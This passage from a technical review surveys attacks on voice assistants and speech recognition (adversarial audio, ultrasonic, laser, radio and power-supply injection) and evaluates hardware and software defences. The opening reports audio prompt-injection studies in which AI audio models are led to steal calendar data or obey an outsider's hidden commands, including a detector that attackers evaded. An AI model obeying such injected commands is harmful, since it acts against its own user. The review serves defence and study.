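The results varied between models. SpeechGPT, which represents sound with a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, misbehaved in 15 to 42 per cent of attempts, depending on the instruction. The researchers think such a small vocabulary left little room to alter the sound. Another model, Voxtral-Mini, completed the calendar theft in only 59 per cent of attempts because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

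The alterations are supposed to sound like natural echo. Chen and colleagues call them imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures of sound quality and did not test human listeners. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the scores do not show whether a listener would notice the echo itself. They also gave the models the recordings as files, without using a loudspeaker or microphone.

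Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied a situation closer to everyday phone use, in which an outsider's command overlaps with the user's speech. Across 11 models and ten ways of disguising the command, the attack succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts on average, and in 69 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. These tests used digitally mixed sound and simulated tools. The researchers also tested ultrasonic commands on a commercial AI phone with 20 volunteers. The commands worked about 60 per cent of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them.

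Not all of these commands are adversarial examples. One of the most successful disguises, at 72 per cent, was to give the command in a foreign language. The model interpreted the words correctly, though a bystander who did not speak the language would not have understood them. The error was that the model followed a command from someone other than its user. An assistant that accepts commands from any voice is vulnerable to injected speech for the same reason.

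Liu and colleagues suggest that models with better audio perception are more exposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack rate, at 27 per cent, but it followed only 42 per cent of ordinary instructions even without an attack, so its resistance may be partly due to a general difficulty following spoken instructions. Accurate recognition doesn't always bring high exposure, however, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash followed ordinary instructions best and had a below-average attack rate of 45 per cent.

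### What the attacker has to know

To make an adversarial example, an attacker needs to know how the recogniser responds, either from its internal workings or from many trials. Chen and colleagues needed the full design and parameters of each model they attacked. They then tried the resulting sounds on commercial services. Against two services built on models closely related to the originals, 52 to 98 per cent of the attempts worked, depending on the misbehaviour. Against a service that shared only the audio component, 14 to 65 per cent worked. These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because the researchers tried only sounds that had already worked on the original model.

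The choice of recogniser matters much less for injection, since any recogniser that understands ordinary speech will understand a good copy of it. The attacker has to know how the device responds to interference. Fokkens and colleagues found that a radio attack that worked on one smart speaker had no effect on another manufacturer's. Updating the recognition model can therefore disrupt an adversarial attack without affecting injection, and switching phones can stop injection even if the new phone runs the same assistant.

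Adversarial audio can also reach more people than electrical interference can. An adversarial example is an audio file, so an attacker can put it in a popular video and reach thousands of devices at once, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2016. Interference fades with distance and requires equipment near the device or on the wiring that serves it. However, the interference attack is silent, except for any reply from the assistant.

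### Why each repair misses the other attack

Developers retrain a recogniser against adversarial audio by collecting examples, labelling each one with what a person hears in it, and training the model to output that label. For altered music, the right label is "no speech". For an injected command such as "open the door", a person who listens to the recording hears those words, so the right label is the one the model already outputs.

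Developers could train the recogniser to label injected commands as "no speech", but it would then have to reject recordings nearly identical to the owner's real commands. Retraining it to cope better with noise could also make it accept weaker or more distorted injected speech. Software can instead look for traces of the interference, such as the extra harmonics that the square law predicts. This kind of detector checks where a signal came from, which is a separate task from recognising the words.

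Other defences against adversarial audio rely on signs that a sound has confused the model. Chen and colleagues measured a model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, and found that their altered recordings drew it away from the user's request. A detector based on this shift caught 93 per cent of the attacks, but only 69 per cent after the researchers redesigned them to evade it. Warning the model about hidden instructions made little difference to most kinds of attack, and asking it to check its own answers caught only 28 per cent. There is no reason to expect an injected command to cause such a shift in attention, because the model processes it as a normal request.

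Shielding weakens electrical interference but does not stop adversarial audio, which enters as sound through the microphone opening, at the frequencies of ordinary speech and music. Anything that blocked that sound would also block the owner's voice.

A few measures work against both attacks because they apply to the command however it reaches the device. For example, the confirmation prompts that Voxtral-Mini tends to produce would be just as useful against a command that arrived by radio, as long as the attacker could not inject a "yes".

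### Ultrasound from special and ordinary loudspeakers

The contrast between attacking the recogniser and attacking the microphone goes back to *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017), which used ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear. The microphone circuit's nonlinearity recovers speech from an ultrasonic wave, as it does from a radio wave. The commands worked in all 50 attempts on an Android phone 3 metres away and in 40 of 50 on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

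Ultrasound thus works by the same mechanism as radio injection but, like adversarial audio, reaches the microphone as vibrations in the air. The recogniser transcribes the recording correctly, although nobody in the room could have heard any speech. A radio shield does not block the attack, because the sound wave enters through the microphone's opening.

*DolphinAttack*, another ultrasonic attack from 2017, had a range of up to 1.75 metres. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that turning up the power does not help much, because the attacker's loudspeaker is nonlinear too, so at high power it recovers the speech and plays it aloud. Another team split the signal among 61 loudspeakers to avoid this and reached about 7.6 metres.

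In 2023, *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu, showed that an attacker does not need a special loudspeaker. The attack uses sounds near the upper limit of human hearing, which ordinary phones and computers can play but most people barely notice. A malicious app or video could therefore use the victim's own loudspeaker to command the assistant on the same device, or on another device up to 4.6 metres away. The attacker can be anywhere, which gives this silent attack some of the reach of adversarial audio.

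The assistant's reply could still reveal the attack. When one device both plays and receives the command, an attacker can silence Siri's reply because Siri's volume is set separately from the volume for music and video. Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana use one volume setting for replies and media, so silencing the reply would also silence the command.

The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both *DolphinAttack* and NUIT. Xia and colleagues traced this to a low-gain amplifier, which made the microphone only weakly nonlinear. They advise against copying the design because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. They propose a software detector instead. It made no errors, but they tested it only in simulation because they had no access to the voice assistants' code.

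### Laser light

Sugawara and colleagues found that MEMS microphones respond to light as if it were sound. They gave commands to devices up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test, by varying a laser's brightness to match a voice. Many smart speakers needed 5 milliwatts, the power of an ordinary laser pointer, while phones and tablets needed about 60. The attack also worked through closed windows.

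Laser attacks are signal injection in the full sense, because the microphone's output never began as speech in the air and the recogniser interprets it correctly. Unlike radio and mains attacks, they require a clear view of the microphone's opening. That view also lets the attacker see whether the attack has worked, since many smart speakers light up when they accept a command. Sugawara and colleagues assumed that the attacker could study another device of the same model beforehand, and they did not have to adjust the method for individual devices.

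*LaserAdv* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of attack. Its laser added an adversarial alteration to whatever the victim was saying, rather than carrying a spoken command of its own. "Go to school", for instance, could become "go home". A single alteration changed up to 100, 92 and 88 per cent of 12,260 spoken commands into the attacker's choice on three recognisers, and the attack reached 120 metres. The microphone responds to light as if it were sound, and the recogniser also gets the words wrong. Blocking the light would stop the attack, and retraining the recogniser might weaken it.

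### Speech from a power supply

SingAttack, described by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Remote Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems Using Sound from Power Supply*, uses the mains, as Lopes Esteves and Kasmi did, but to produce real sound. Fluctuations in the current make parts inside a power adapter vibrate and give off a faint, speech-like noise, which the microphone of a nearby phone or smart speaker picks up.

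To confirm that sound was responsible, they tested the equipment in a radio-blocking Faraday cage and in sound-absorbing foam. The attack still worked with only the smart speaker in the cage. It failed with only the speaker in the foam, but worked again when the speaker's power supply was in the foam too. Dai and colleagues had found the reverse with wireless chargers, whose magnetic field produced false sound even in a microphone without its transducer.

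SingAttack is therefore not signal injection, even though it travels along electrical wiring. The microphone picked up a real sound in the room. Shielding the microphone would not help, as the cage test showed. Yang and colleagues suggest filtering the mains supply or, more cheaply, using software to check the direction and loudness of a voice.

It is less clear whether the recogniser made a mistake. The researchers used a formula that compares acoustic features to measure how closely the noise resembled a voice, and did not ask people what they heard. If a listener would have heard only a buzz, SingAttack also relies on the difference between human and machine recognition that adversarial audio exploits.

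The paper's summary reports a distortion of 7.8 at 23 metres, which is a score from this formula, not a success rate. The researchers counted any score below 8 as close enough to a real voice. In tests on a Samsung S7 at that distance, the commands worked 60 per cent of the time with one computer producing the fluctuations and every time with four. The team repeated each command five times and reported the highest accuracy, so an ordinary attempt would probably do worse.

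The attack also needs a working power supply within about 30 centimetres of the microphone, and it worked poorly or not at all when the attacker and victim were connected to different distribution boxes. The sound measured 30 to 40 decibels at 10 centimetres but 10 to 15 at half a metre, so the owner would probably have to be very close to notice it. Yang and colleagues assume the device is not in use, and that the attacker knows its model and has recordings of the owner's voice.

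### The attacks compared

| Attack | Weak point | What a bystander hears | What the attacker must know | What can stop it working elsewhere | Repairs that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial audio | Errors in the recognition model | Noise, or slightly altered music or speech | The model's design, or its response to many trials | A different model, loudspeaker or microphone | Retraining, detecting altered sound |
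| Ultrasound | Nonlinear microphone circuit | Nothing, unless the loudspeaker leaks speech | How the microphone responds to ultrasound | A covered or less nonlinear microphone | Blocking or detecting ultrasound |
| Near-ultrasound | Nonlinear microphone circuit | Little or nothing | How the assistant and microphone respond | A less nonlinear microphone | Detecting near-ultrasound |
| Laser light | Microphone's response to light | Nothing | The device's model and the position of its microphone | No clear view of the microphone | Keeping light out of the microphone |
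| Sound from a power supply | Assistant's acceptance of any nearby voice-like sound | A faint noise at close range | The device's model and the owner's voice | A separate distribution box, or no power supply nearby | Filtering the mains, checking the sound's direction |
| Electrical interference | Assumption that microphone output began as sound | Nothing | How the device and any wiring respond to interference | A different device or circuit layout | Shields, filters, checks on the signal's origin |

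## Hardware defences

Interference must reach the microphone's amplifier as a voltage before it can become false speech. Some hardware defences weaken that voltage before it reaches the amplifier, using shields, filters, paired wires or a better board layout. Others detect the false signal after it enters the circuit and sometimes cancel it.

### Shields

A conductive layer around a circuit reflects and absorbs radio waves. To measure the effect, Foo Kune and colleagues coated the outside of a webcam with a conductor, leaving large holes for the lens, the microphone, two buttons and the stand. Even with the holes, the coating cut the interfering signal by more than 40 decibels. (Every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power, and every 20 a tenfold drop in voltage.)

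They conclude that an attacker would need 10,000 times as much power, or 800 watts instead of the 80 milliwatts in their webcam test. That is right if they measured the radio-frequency voltage, but the "recovered" signal they describe may be the sound in the recording. Under the square law, false sound drops by twice as many decibels as the interference that causes it, so a 40-decibel drop in sound would mean only a 20-decibel drop in interference. The attacker would then need 100 times as much power, or 8 watts.

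Shields add weight and bulk, and they leak at seams, displays, ventilation holes and cable openings, according to Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2022). A phone has to send and receive radio signals, so it can't be a sealed metal box, and manufacturers shield the microphone instead. That shield needs an opening for sound and a good connection to ground. In the smart speaker Fokkens and colleagues studied, the ground connection was poor at radio frequencies, and the microphone's metal lid helped bring the interference in.

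### Why a charging field gets through

Dai and colleagues calculated that a microphone's shield is too thin to do much against a wireless charger. Metal weakens a changing field that passes through it, but the lower the frequency, the thicker the metal must be to have the same effect. The copper in the shields they considered is about two thousandths of a millimetre thick, which by their calculation is enough only for frequencies at least 10,000 times higher than the charger's. The necessary thickness grows with the square root of that ratio, so the copper would have to be 100 times thicker, or about a fifth of a millimetre, which is a lot to add to a component only about a millimetre high.

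Filters also leave a gap at the charging frequency. Dai and colleagues examined a widely used microphone filter designed mainly to stop interference from mobile phones. They write that existing protection starts at about 1,000 times the charging frequency, but later in the paper they put the starting point at ten times.

Ferrite mostly redirects the interfering field. The ferrite sheet behind a phone's charging coil pushes the field towards the microphones at the edges, but ferrite wrapped around a whole test microphone kept it out. The weakness therefore lies in where phone makers put the ferrite rather than in the material.

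Dai and colleagues suggest redesigning the microphone's package or making the phone's casing from a material such as mu-metal, an alloy that draws magnetic fields into itself. They also recommend limiting charging power, but they did not test any of these changes on a phone. Zhang notes that designers usually avoid magnetic shielding because of its weight and cost.

### Filters, paired wires and board layout

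Foo Kune and colleagues built a low-pass filter that weakened the carrier in their webcam attack by more than 40 decibels, but its cutoff was about 10,000 times higher than the highest audio frequency it had to pass. The test therefore doesn't show how well filtering works in the wide range between those frequencies. Real filters can also fail at very high frequencies. Zhang cites work showing that stray electrical effects in small components can turn a low-pass filter into one that blocks only a limited band, letting higher frequencies through.

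A filter cannot remove interference that is already at speech frequencies without also removing the owner's voice. The add-on charging pad that Dai and colleagues built produces this kind of interference.

Differential wiring carries a signal as the voltage difference between two wires, so interference that affects both equally cancels out. Foo Kune and colleagues measured a 30-decibel improvement, but on a pacemaker lead rather than a microphone. Cancellation was incomplete because the two conductors did not pick up exactly the same interference. In open air, an 80-milliwatt source 20 centimetres away still produced a difference of about 5 millivolts, five times a typical microphone signal.

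Differential wiring does not make a connection immune to interference, although many engineers believe it does. Zhang tested the wiring on a type of data network used in cars, which sends digital messages over a pair of wires. With a coil about 5 centimetres from the wires, Zhang could insert complete false messages, although only 3 in every 1,000 attempts succeeded.

Board layout determines how well the wiring works as an antenna. According to an analysis that Zhang cites, halving the length of a track forces an attacker to use four times the power, and surrounding the track with grounded metal reduces interference by about 15 decibels. Dai and colleagues cite a study of microphone packages in which better grounding and a metal coating around the sound opening reduced interference by 14 decibels. These changes add little weight to a phone, but they require the manufacturer to redesign the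 board or the microphone, so they can't be made to phones already on sale.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks and defences in *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*. They rate shields and filters as weak defences because an attacker can overcome them with more power. They rate layout changes much higher because an attacker cannot exploit a circuit that picks up no interference, but they note that few researchers have tested such changes under realistic conditions.

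### Measuring the interference separately

Because some interference will always get in, Foo Kune and colleagues also proposed ways to detect it. They add an antenna or a spare conductor that picks up interference but not the signal the sensor is meant to measure. The device then compares the present level on that conductor with the level in a quiet place:

contamination = RMS(now) / RMS(quiet)

Root mean square (RMS) is an average size that treats upward and downward swings alike. In open-air tests on heart implants, false signals stopped the pacemaker from working properly when the contamination reached 2.1. The researchers did not establish a corresponding threshold for microphones.

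The spare conductor can also help remove the false signal. An adaptive filter learns to estimate the interference in the sensor from the interference on the conductor, then subtracts that estimate. When the researchers tried this against a forged heartbeat, the error was large at first but shrank within a few cycles.

This would not work as well for a microphone under radio attack. The filter is designed for a false signal that is proportional to the interference on the conductor, but false speech depends on the square of that interference. The conductor carries only a fast radio wave, and rescaling and delaying that wave cannot produce the speech an amplifier recovers from it. A phone's own transmissions could also trigger a false alarm. Jiang, Long and colleagues say the main limitation of this type of detector is the difficulty of telling an attack from ordinary interference.

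Another proposal for heart implants does not require measuring the interference. Heart tissue cannot contract again immediately after a beat. The implant sends a weak pulse during this pause, and there should be no response for about a fifth of a second. If a second beat appears on the wire, either that beat or the one before it is false. Foo Kune and colleagues tried this only on a simulated heart, but checking for a signal when there should be none also suits microphones.

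### Switching the microphone off

In 2020, Zhang and Kasper Rasmussen proposed switching off a microphone's transducer at secret moments while leaving the amplifier on. Sound then produces no signal, so the amplifier's output should stay level. If it doesn't, interference has entered the wiring.

Zhang's thesis explains that the device generates a random sequence of ones and zeros, each of which controls one short cycle. The transducer is off for half of each cycle and on for the other half. A one puts the off half first, and a zero puts it second.

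To escape detection, an attacker has to interfere only during the on halves, which means guessing the order in every cycle. The chance of guessing correctly for *k* cycles is

1 / 2^*k*

The chance is 1 in 1,024 for ten cycles and about one in a million for 20. In Zhang's experiment, the microphone went through 40,000 cycles a second, so 20 cycles lasted half a millisecond, much less than a syllable. An attacker could alter one or two cycles without being detected, but this would add only a brief chirp to the recording, which a filter could remove.

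Zhang tested the method on an off-the-shelf microphone module, with an antenna and a phone's loudspeaker each 10 centimetres away. The antenna transmitted at 1 milliwatt or less. The detector raised the alarm in all 100 recordings of interference alone and all 100 of interference with real sound, but in none of the 100 recordings of real sound alone. With 100 recordings of each kind, the true error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 3 per cent.

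The result confirms that interference shows up while the transducer is off, but it does not test whether an attacker could guess the secret sequence. Zhang repeated one fixed sequence of four digits under continuous interference, with no attacker trying to guess the order. Zhang did simulate attackers who guess, but those simulations used only data from a temperature sensor. The injected sound was also a steady tone, not speech.

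Switching the transducer on and off so quickly barely affected the sound. After Zhang removed the off periods, the recording of a tone was no noisier than an ordinary recording, and the two had a correlation of more than 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

The method mainly requires a fast converter and separate control of the transducer and the amplifier, which a manufacturer may not get from a sealed microphone chip. The converter has to take at least four readings per cycle of the sound's highest frequency, or 80,000 a second for a microphone that covers the full range of human hearing. Zhang used 666,800, partly because readings taken while the signal is rising or falling are useless. Zhang calls the method lightweight. Abdullah and colleagues, who compared the published defences, put it among the cheapest but also the most complex.

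When the detector finds interference, the device discards the recording. This stops the false command but also any command from the owner, so an attacker who keeps transmitting can prevent the assistant from working.

### A microphone circuit that ignores sound

*Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to keep a device working during an attack. A second microphone circuit sits beside the first, with the same layout, amplifier, power supply and ground, but is insensitive to sound. Interference should affect both circuits alike, so any signal from the second must be false.

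This solves the problem with the spare conductor. The second circuit has its own amplifier, which recovers the same false speech from the radio wave, so the device can subtract it directly:

corrected signal = microphone output − *p* × second circuit's output

The factor *p* allows for differences between the two circuits. It would be 1 if they were identical, and Tu and colleagues used 1.1.

They built the system from two identical microphone boards and blocked one microphone with glue. They set the alarm threshold at about twice the highest output measured from the second circuit during ten seconds without interference. They then transmitted 1 milliwatt from an antenna a metre away, injecting tones, noise and speech in five-second bursts. The detector caught every burst, but each recording lasted at most a minute and so contained only a few.

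Subtraction reduced the average level of an injected tone from 0.424 to 0.055, about an eighth of the original. Injected speech fell from 0.140 to 0.027, about a fifth, and noise fell from 0.128 to 0.029.

In the most realistic test, a loudspeaker played "Hey Google, what time is it" while the interference carried other commands, such as one to turn on a fireplace. Tu and colleagues then played the recordings to Google Assistant, which recognised the question about the time in the corrected recording but not in the uncorrected one. An assistant must recognise its owner's speech to be useful during an attack, but this result does not show how often it might still obey the weaker false command in a quiet room, with no real speech to cover it.

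The false speech that remains after subtraction probably comes from small differences between the circuits. If the second circuit's output is 20 per cent too low, a fifth of the false speech stays in the recording. The factor *p* can correct a constant difference, but not one that varies with the interference frequency, which the attacker chooses. Tu and colleagues suggest putting both circuits in one package and replacing the glued microphone with a resistor and a capacitor. Zhang objects that making two nearly identical circuits is difficult and adds to the cost.

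Matched dummy circuits and duplicated signal paths suit microphones better than more complicated sensors. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes them as an approach for simple analog sensors, but as costly and complex for cameras.

### Two amplifiers with opposite errors

Abdullah and colleagues also use two circuits, but both receive the sound. They connect one microphone to two amplifiers that boost sound equally but respond to interference in opposite directions.

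The difference comes from the transistors at the amplifiers' inputs, which are n-type in one amplifier and p-type in the other. The number *b* in the square-law formula is positive for one amplifier and negative for the other, so the same burst of interference pushes one output up and the other down, while speech moves both outputs in the same direction.

A converter measures both outputs at the same instant. Let *x* be the number that real sound alone would produce, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the errors that interference adds. The two readings are

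*y*₁ = *x* + *e*₁

*y*₂ = *x* + *e*₂

Software combines them in a weighted sum, with a weight *α* on the first reading and the rest on the second:

*y* = *α*·*y*₁ + (1 − *α*)·*y*₂ = *x* + *α*·*e*₁ + (1 − *α*)·*e*₂

The weights add up to 1, so the real sound comes through unchanged whatever *α* is. The errors cancel if

*α*·*e*₁ + (1 − *α*)·*e*₂ = 0

which gives

*α* = −*e*₂ / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Suppose interference adds 14 counts to the first reading and subtracts 7 from the second, where a count is the smallest step the converter can record. The first amplifier has the larger error, so it gets the smaller weight: *α* is 7/21, or 1/3, and the second amplifier's weight is 2/3. The weighted errors are +4⅔ and −4⅔, which sum to zero.

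The paper's formula omits the minus sign. With the same errors, it gives a weight of −1/3, which leaves an error of −14 counts, as large as the worse amplifier's error alone. The omission seems to be a printing error, because the researchers used a positive weight, 0.37.

One weight works for weak and strong interference because both errors grow by the same factor. Under the square law, doubling the interference voltage turns errors of +14 and −7 into +56 and −28, and a weight of 1/3 still cancels them. A manufacturer can therefore find the weight by applying a steady carrier and measuring how far each output shifts. Real amplifiers follow the square law only roughly, so Abdullah and colleagues recommend choosing the weight that works best over a range of strengths and frequencies. Their value of 0.37 would leave less than one count of error from the original +14 and −7. They also advise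 recalibrating periodically, because temperature and age change the amplifiers.

Subtracting one reading from the other removes the real sound and leaves only the errors:

*y*₁ − *y*₂ = *e*₁ − *e*₂

In the example, this difference is 14 − (−7), or 21 counts. The researchers set the alarm at 6 counts, just above the noise in their circuit. The alarm does not depend on *α*, so it can warn of an attack even if the cancellation is poorly adjusted.

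This defence depends on the amplifiers boosting sound equally. If their gains differed by 1 per cent, speech that reached 1,000 counts would leave a difference of 10 counts, enough to set off a false alarm. Abdullah and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate.

### How well the two amplifiers worked

The researchers built a prototype from two commercial amplifiers and a 12-bit converter. They played five spoken words as real commands and injected the same words one second later as false ones. They then fed each amplifier's output and the weighted sum to a neural network that could recognise only about ten single words. They repeated the test 100 times at one setting, then varied the strength and frequency of the interference.

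| Output | Level during the attack, in counts | False commands recognised | Range across all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First amplifier alone | 14.06 | 88% | 20.2–96.2% |
| Second amplifier alone | 6.96 | 61.3% | 12.4–93.4% |
| Weighted sum | 4.09 | 0.4% | 0.2–6.2% |

The alarm detected every attack in the 100 repetitions. Abdullah and colleagues report a detection rate above 99.8 per cent, which fits 500 injected words, five in each repetition, with no misses. With 500 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

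The weighted sum also protected the owner's commands. When real and false words overlapped, the recogniser identified all five real words from the weighted sum but only one from either amplifier alone.

The paper's abstract is more favourable than its results. According to the abstract, the defence blocked more than 99.6 per cent of false commands at every strength up to the maximum tested, but this figure comes from the main test. At the worst setting, the defence blocked 93.8 per cent.

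The abstract also states that the method cuts the power of the false signal by 19 decibels. In the body of the paper, the researchers attach this figure to a drop from 14.33 counts to 4.09. But

20 × log₁₀(14.33 / 4.09) ≈ 11 decibels

which is a reduction to about a twelfth of the power, whereas 19 decibels would be a reduction to about an eightieth. The larger figure does fit the highest levels in the wider set of tests, 45.61 counts for the first amplifier and 4.91 for the weighted sum. The true suppression in the main test may also be more than 11 decibels, because the remaining 4.09 counts are about the level of the circuit's own noise, and a false signal weaker than that would not show up in the measurement.

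The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers fed both the sound and the interference into the board by cable, which gave the two amplifiers almost the same interference. Radio waves might reach them unequally, so the researchers recommend short, matching connections placed close together. If the second amplifier in the earlier example received only half the voltage, its error would shrink from −7 to −1.75, and a weight of 1/3 would leave 3.5 counts of false signal. The difference between the outputs would be 15.75, still well above the alarm threshold. Uneven interference should therefore affect detection less than cancellation.

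A recogniser with such a small vocabulary is also a poor stand-in for a voice assistant. An assistant uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one, so it might recognise a weak false command that the test network rejected. The researchers expect the cancellation to become incomplete at interference levels above those tested, although the alarm should still work.

The two-amplifier design would miss interference that already varies at the rate of speech, such as the field from Dai and colleagues' add-on pad. This interference needs no demodulation, so both amplifiers would boost it equally, as they do real sound. It would not appear in the difference, and the weighted sum would not remove it. Secret switching and a dummy circuit could both detect the field in principle, because it enters the wiring whether or not the transducer is working. None of the three designs would stop an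 altered charging cable that imitates a headset, because that attack doesn't use the phone's own microphone circuit.

Abdullah and colleagues rate their own method best or second best in every category of their comparison. The comparison omits *Transduction Shield*, the closest alternative, which also detects and corrects false signals. Tu and colleagues tested it with interference sent through the air. The two-amplifier design has the advantage of not needing a second transducer or a substitute for one. It requires an extra amplifier of the opposite type, circuitry to sample both outputs at once, and a little arithmetic.

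### What has reached products

Manufacturers have adopted shields and filters. In 2013, Foo Kune and colleagues found no shielding in most of the consumer devices they tested, and few filters. Ten years later, Dai and colleagues described metal shields and interference filters as normal parts of a phone's microphone. They cite guidance from the chip maker Infineon that recommends capacitors to filter interference, a resistor or ferrite in series with the microphone, and good connections to the board's ground. These measures mainly target accidental interference, such as the buzz from a mobile phone.

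Secret switching, dummy circuits and opposite amplifiers appear to have been used only in the laboratory. Zhang, Tu and colleagues, and Abdullah and colleagues do not name any phone or smart speaker that uses their designs. A manufacturer could have adopted something similar without announcing it, but Jiang, Long and colleagues, who reviewed more than 80 papers on electromagnetic attacks and defences, report that most proposed defences lack both experimental testing and real-world use.

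Jiang, Long and colleagues put part of the blame on how researchers publish. More than 70 papers describing attacks appeared between 2013 and 2025, and many end with a short list of defences the researchers had not tried. They argue that such lists make the problem look easier to solve than it is. They also think that attacks demonstrated only at close range give manufacturers little reason to pay for protection.

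All three detection designs would have to go into the microphone chip or the circuit around it, so they could protect new devices but not phones people already own.

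## Software defences and limits on what a voice may do

A software update or a changed setting can protect a phone already in use. Before acting on a recording, an assistant can check for the wake word, whose voice it is, and whether a live person is speaking. All three checks usually rely on the recording, which interference can forge. Confirmation steps and permissions instead limit what a forged recording can do.

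### The wake word

A wake-word detector checks only whether a recording contains the right phrase, so a good injected copy also passes. When Giechaskiel and colleagues injected "OK Google" by wire in 2019, the phone responded every time.

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi suggest letting owners choose their own wake word. An attacker would then have to learn each victim's phrase, so one prepared signal could no longer work on every phone. The protection would be modest, because anyone nearby can hear the owner say the phrase. The owner would also have to pick a phrase that never comes up in conversation. iPhone owners don't have this choice. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 offers "Siri", "Hey Siri", both on some models, or neither.

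Turning off the wake word removes the usual way for an injected command to activate the assistant. The owner can still start Siri with the side button or by typing, but loses hands-free use. A less restrictive option is to place the iPhone face down, since Apple says it then does not respond to the wake word. This would suit a phone charging by cable on a desk, but not one on a wireless charging pad, where it normally lies on its back.

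Some attacks start the assistant without the wake word. Researchers have imitated the press of a headset button, by radio and through an altered cable, and a touch on the frame of smart glasses. To defend against the altered cable, Wang and colleagues recommend turning off the option that lets a headset start the assistant. This blocks the false button press, but it also stops people from starting the assistant with the real button while their phone is in a pocket. Wang and colleagues write that the attacker could then no longer activate the assistant, though this may not be true if the phone also accepts a spoken wake word through the headset.

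### Whose voice it is

Speaker verification compares a voice with samples the owner recorded during set-up. It can establish that the voice resembles the owner's, but not that the owner is speaking, so an injected recording of the owner can pass the check.

Sugawara and colleagues distinguish speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking in order to personalise the answer, from speaker authentication, which blocks commands from unauthorised voices. The smart speakers in their 2020 laser study offered only recognition, and it was off by default. With it turned on, Google Home and Alexa speakers rejected purchases by an unknown voice, probably because they could not identify which account to charge, but they would still unlock a door for that voice.

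Phones were stricter, but they checked the voice only at the wake word. A phone that had learned a woman's voice carried out a command in a man's voice if the woman's voice had said "Hey Siri" or "OK Google" first. An attacker therefore needed only a few syllables of the owner's voice.

Even those syllables did not have to be in the owner's voice. Sugawara and colleagues enrolled one woman's voice on a Google phone, a Samsung phone, an iPhone and an iPad, then tried the stock voices of an online text-to-speech service. Each device accepted at least one of the service's 18 English voices, none of which had been adjusted to sound like her. They conclude that the check requires some similarity to the owner's voice but does not distinguish voices well enough to stop injected commands. The test used only one enrolled voice, and the devices are now old, so the result does not show how often a current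 phone would accept a stranger's voice.

A voice copied from the owner should be better than a stock one at getting past a restriction to the owner's voice. Fokkens, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this with smart speakers and radio interference in *Machine Learning Voice Synthesis for Intention Electromagnetic Interference Injection*. They trained a generative adversarial network on samples of the target's voice. One part of such a network produces imitations, the other tries to tell them from real samples, and each improves by competing with the other. The researchers report that the synthetic speech, sent by radio, could get past the restriction.

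Abdullah and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to rely on voice authentication. They are also doubtful about software that tries to recognise synthetic speech, because it may reject the owner if it has few samples of the owner's real voice. The InjectEave researchers used a cloned voice in their 2026 attack on a telephone call but did not test it against a phone's speaker verification.

Google no longer treats a matching voice as proof of identity. Android phones once had an option to unlock by voice. According to 9to5Google, users who turned it on were warned that a similar voice or a recording could also unlock the phone. Google left the option out of the Pixel 3, and NDTV (2019) reported that it had been removed from all other Android phones. After that, a matching voice could still bring up email, calendar entries and contacts on a locked phone, but anything further required a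 password or fingerprint. Google now describes Voice Match, its voice-recognition feature, as a way to tell people apart for personalised answers, start the assistant hands-free and recognise a voice better in noise. Turning it off also disables "Hey Google" on the phone.

Speaker verification still gives some protection against interference because it forces an attacker to obtain or imitate a particular voice, so the attacker can't use the same command on every phone in a building. It has no effect if the attacker starts the assistant with a false button press, because the phone then doesn't check the voice.

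### Whether anyone is speaking

Liveness detection checks whether speech comes from a person who is present. Most research on it has dealt with replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the owner through a loudspeaker. Loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies poorly and add distortion, and a detector can learn to recognise these traces. Speech injected through a wire or by interference does not pass through a loudspeaker, so it may not contain them.

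Wang and colleagues tested three such detectors with their altered charging cable. They injected 100 sentences of recorded human speech into an iPhone X and ran each detector on the phone's recordings. Two were the organisers' baseline and the winning entry, STC, from ASVspoof 2017, a research competition in replay detection. The third was Void, a system from 2020. The researchers tried two versions of the injected sound, so the results for two of the detectors are ranges.

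| Detector | Replayed recordings that passed | Injected sentences that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof baseline | 25% | 100% |
| STC | 7% | 63–100% |
| Void | 9% | 40–81% |

The comparison between the columns is rough. Wang and colleagues took the replay figures from earlier papers, which used other recordings, and did not measure replays on their own phone. They also do not report how much genuine speech the detectors would reject, and a detector strict enough to block most attacks can also reject its owner's commands. But the gap is wide enough to support their main point, that a detector that works well against commands replayed through loudspeakers may be nearly useless against commands injected through a cable.

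The detectors had different weaknesses, and the version of the sound that got past Void more often was less successful against STC. A phone that ran all three detectors and rejected anything flagged by at least one would have let through at most 40 per cent of one version and 63 per cent of the other. That is still far too much for a security check, but it suggests that injected speech has some distinctive traces and that detectors trained on it might do better.

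Such a detector could catch radio interference more easily. Ultrasonic and radio commands both leave the harmonics that the square law predicts, while speech from the altered cable does not. Void caught every ultrasonic command in the results that Wang and colleagues quote from its developers. However, Wang and colleagues tested only the cable, so how well Void would detect radio commands is unknown.

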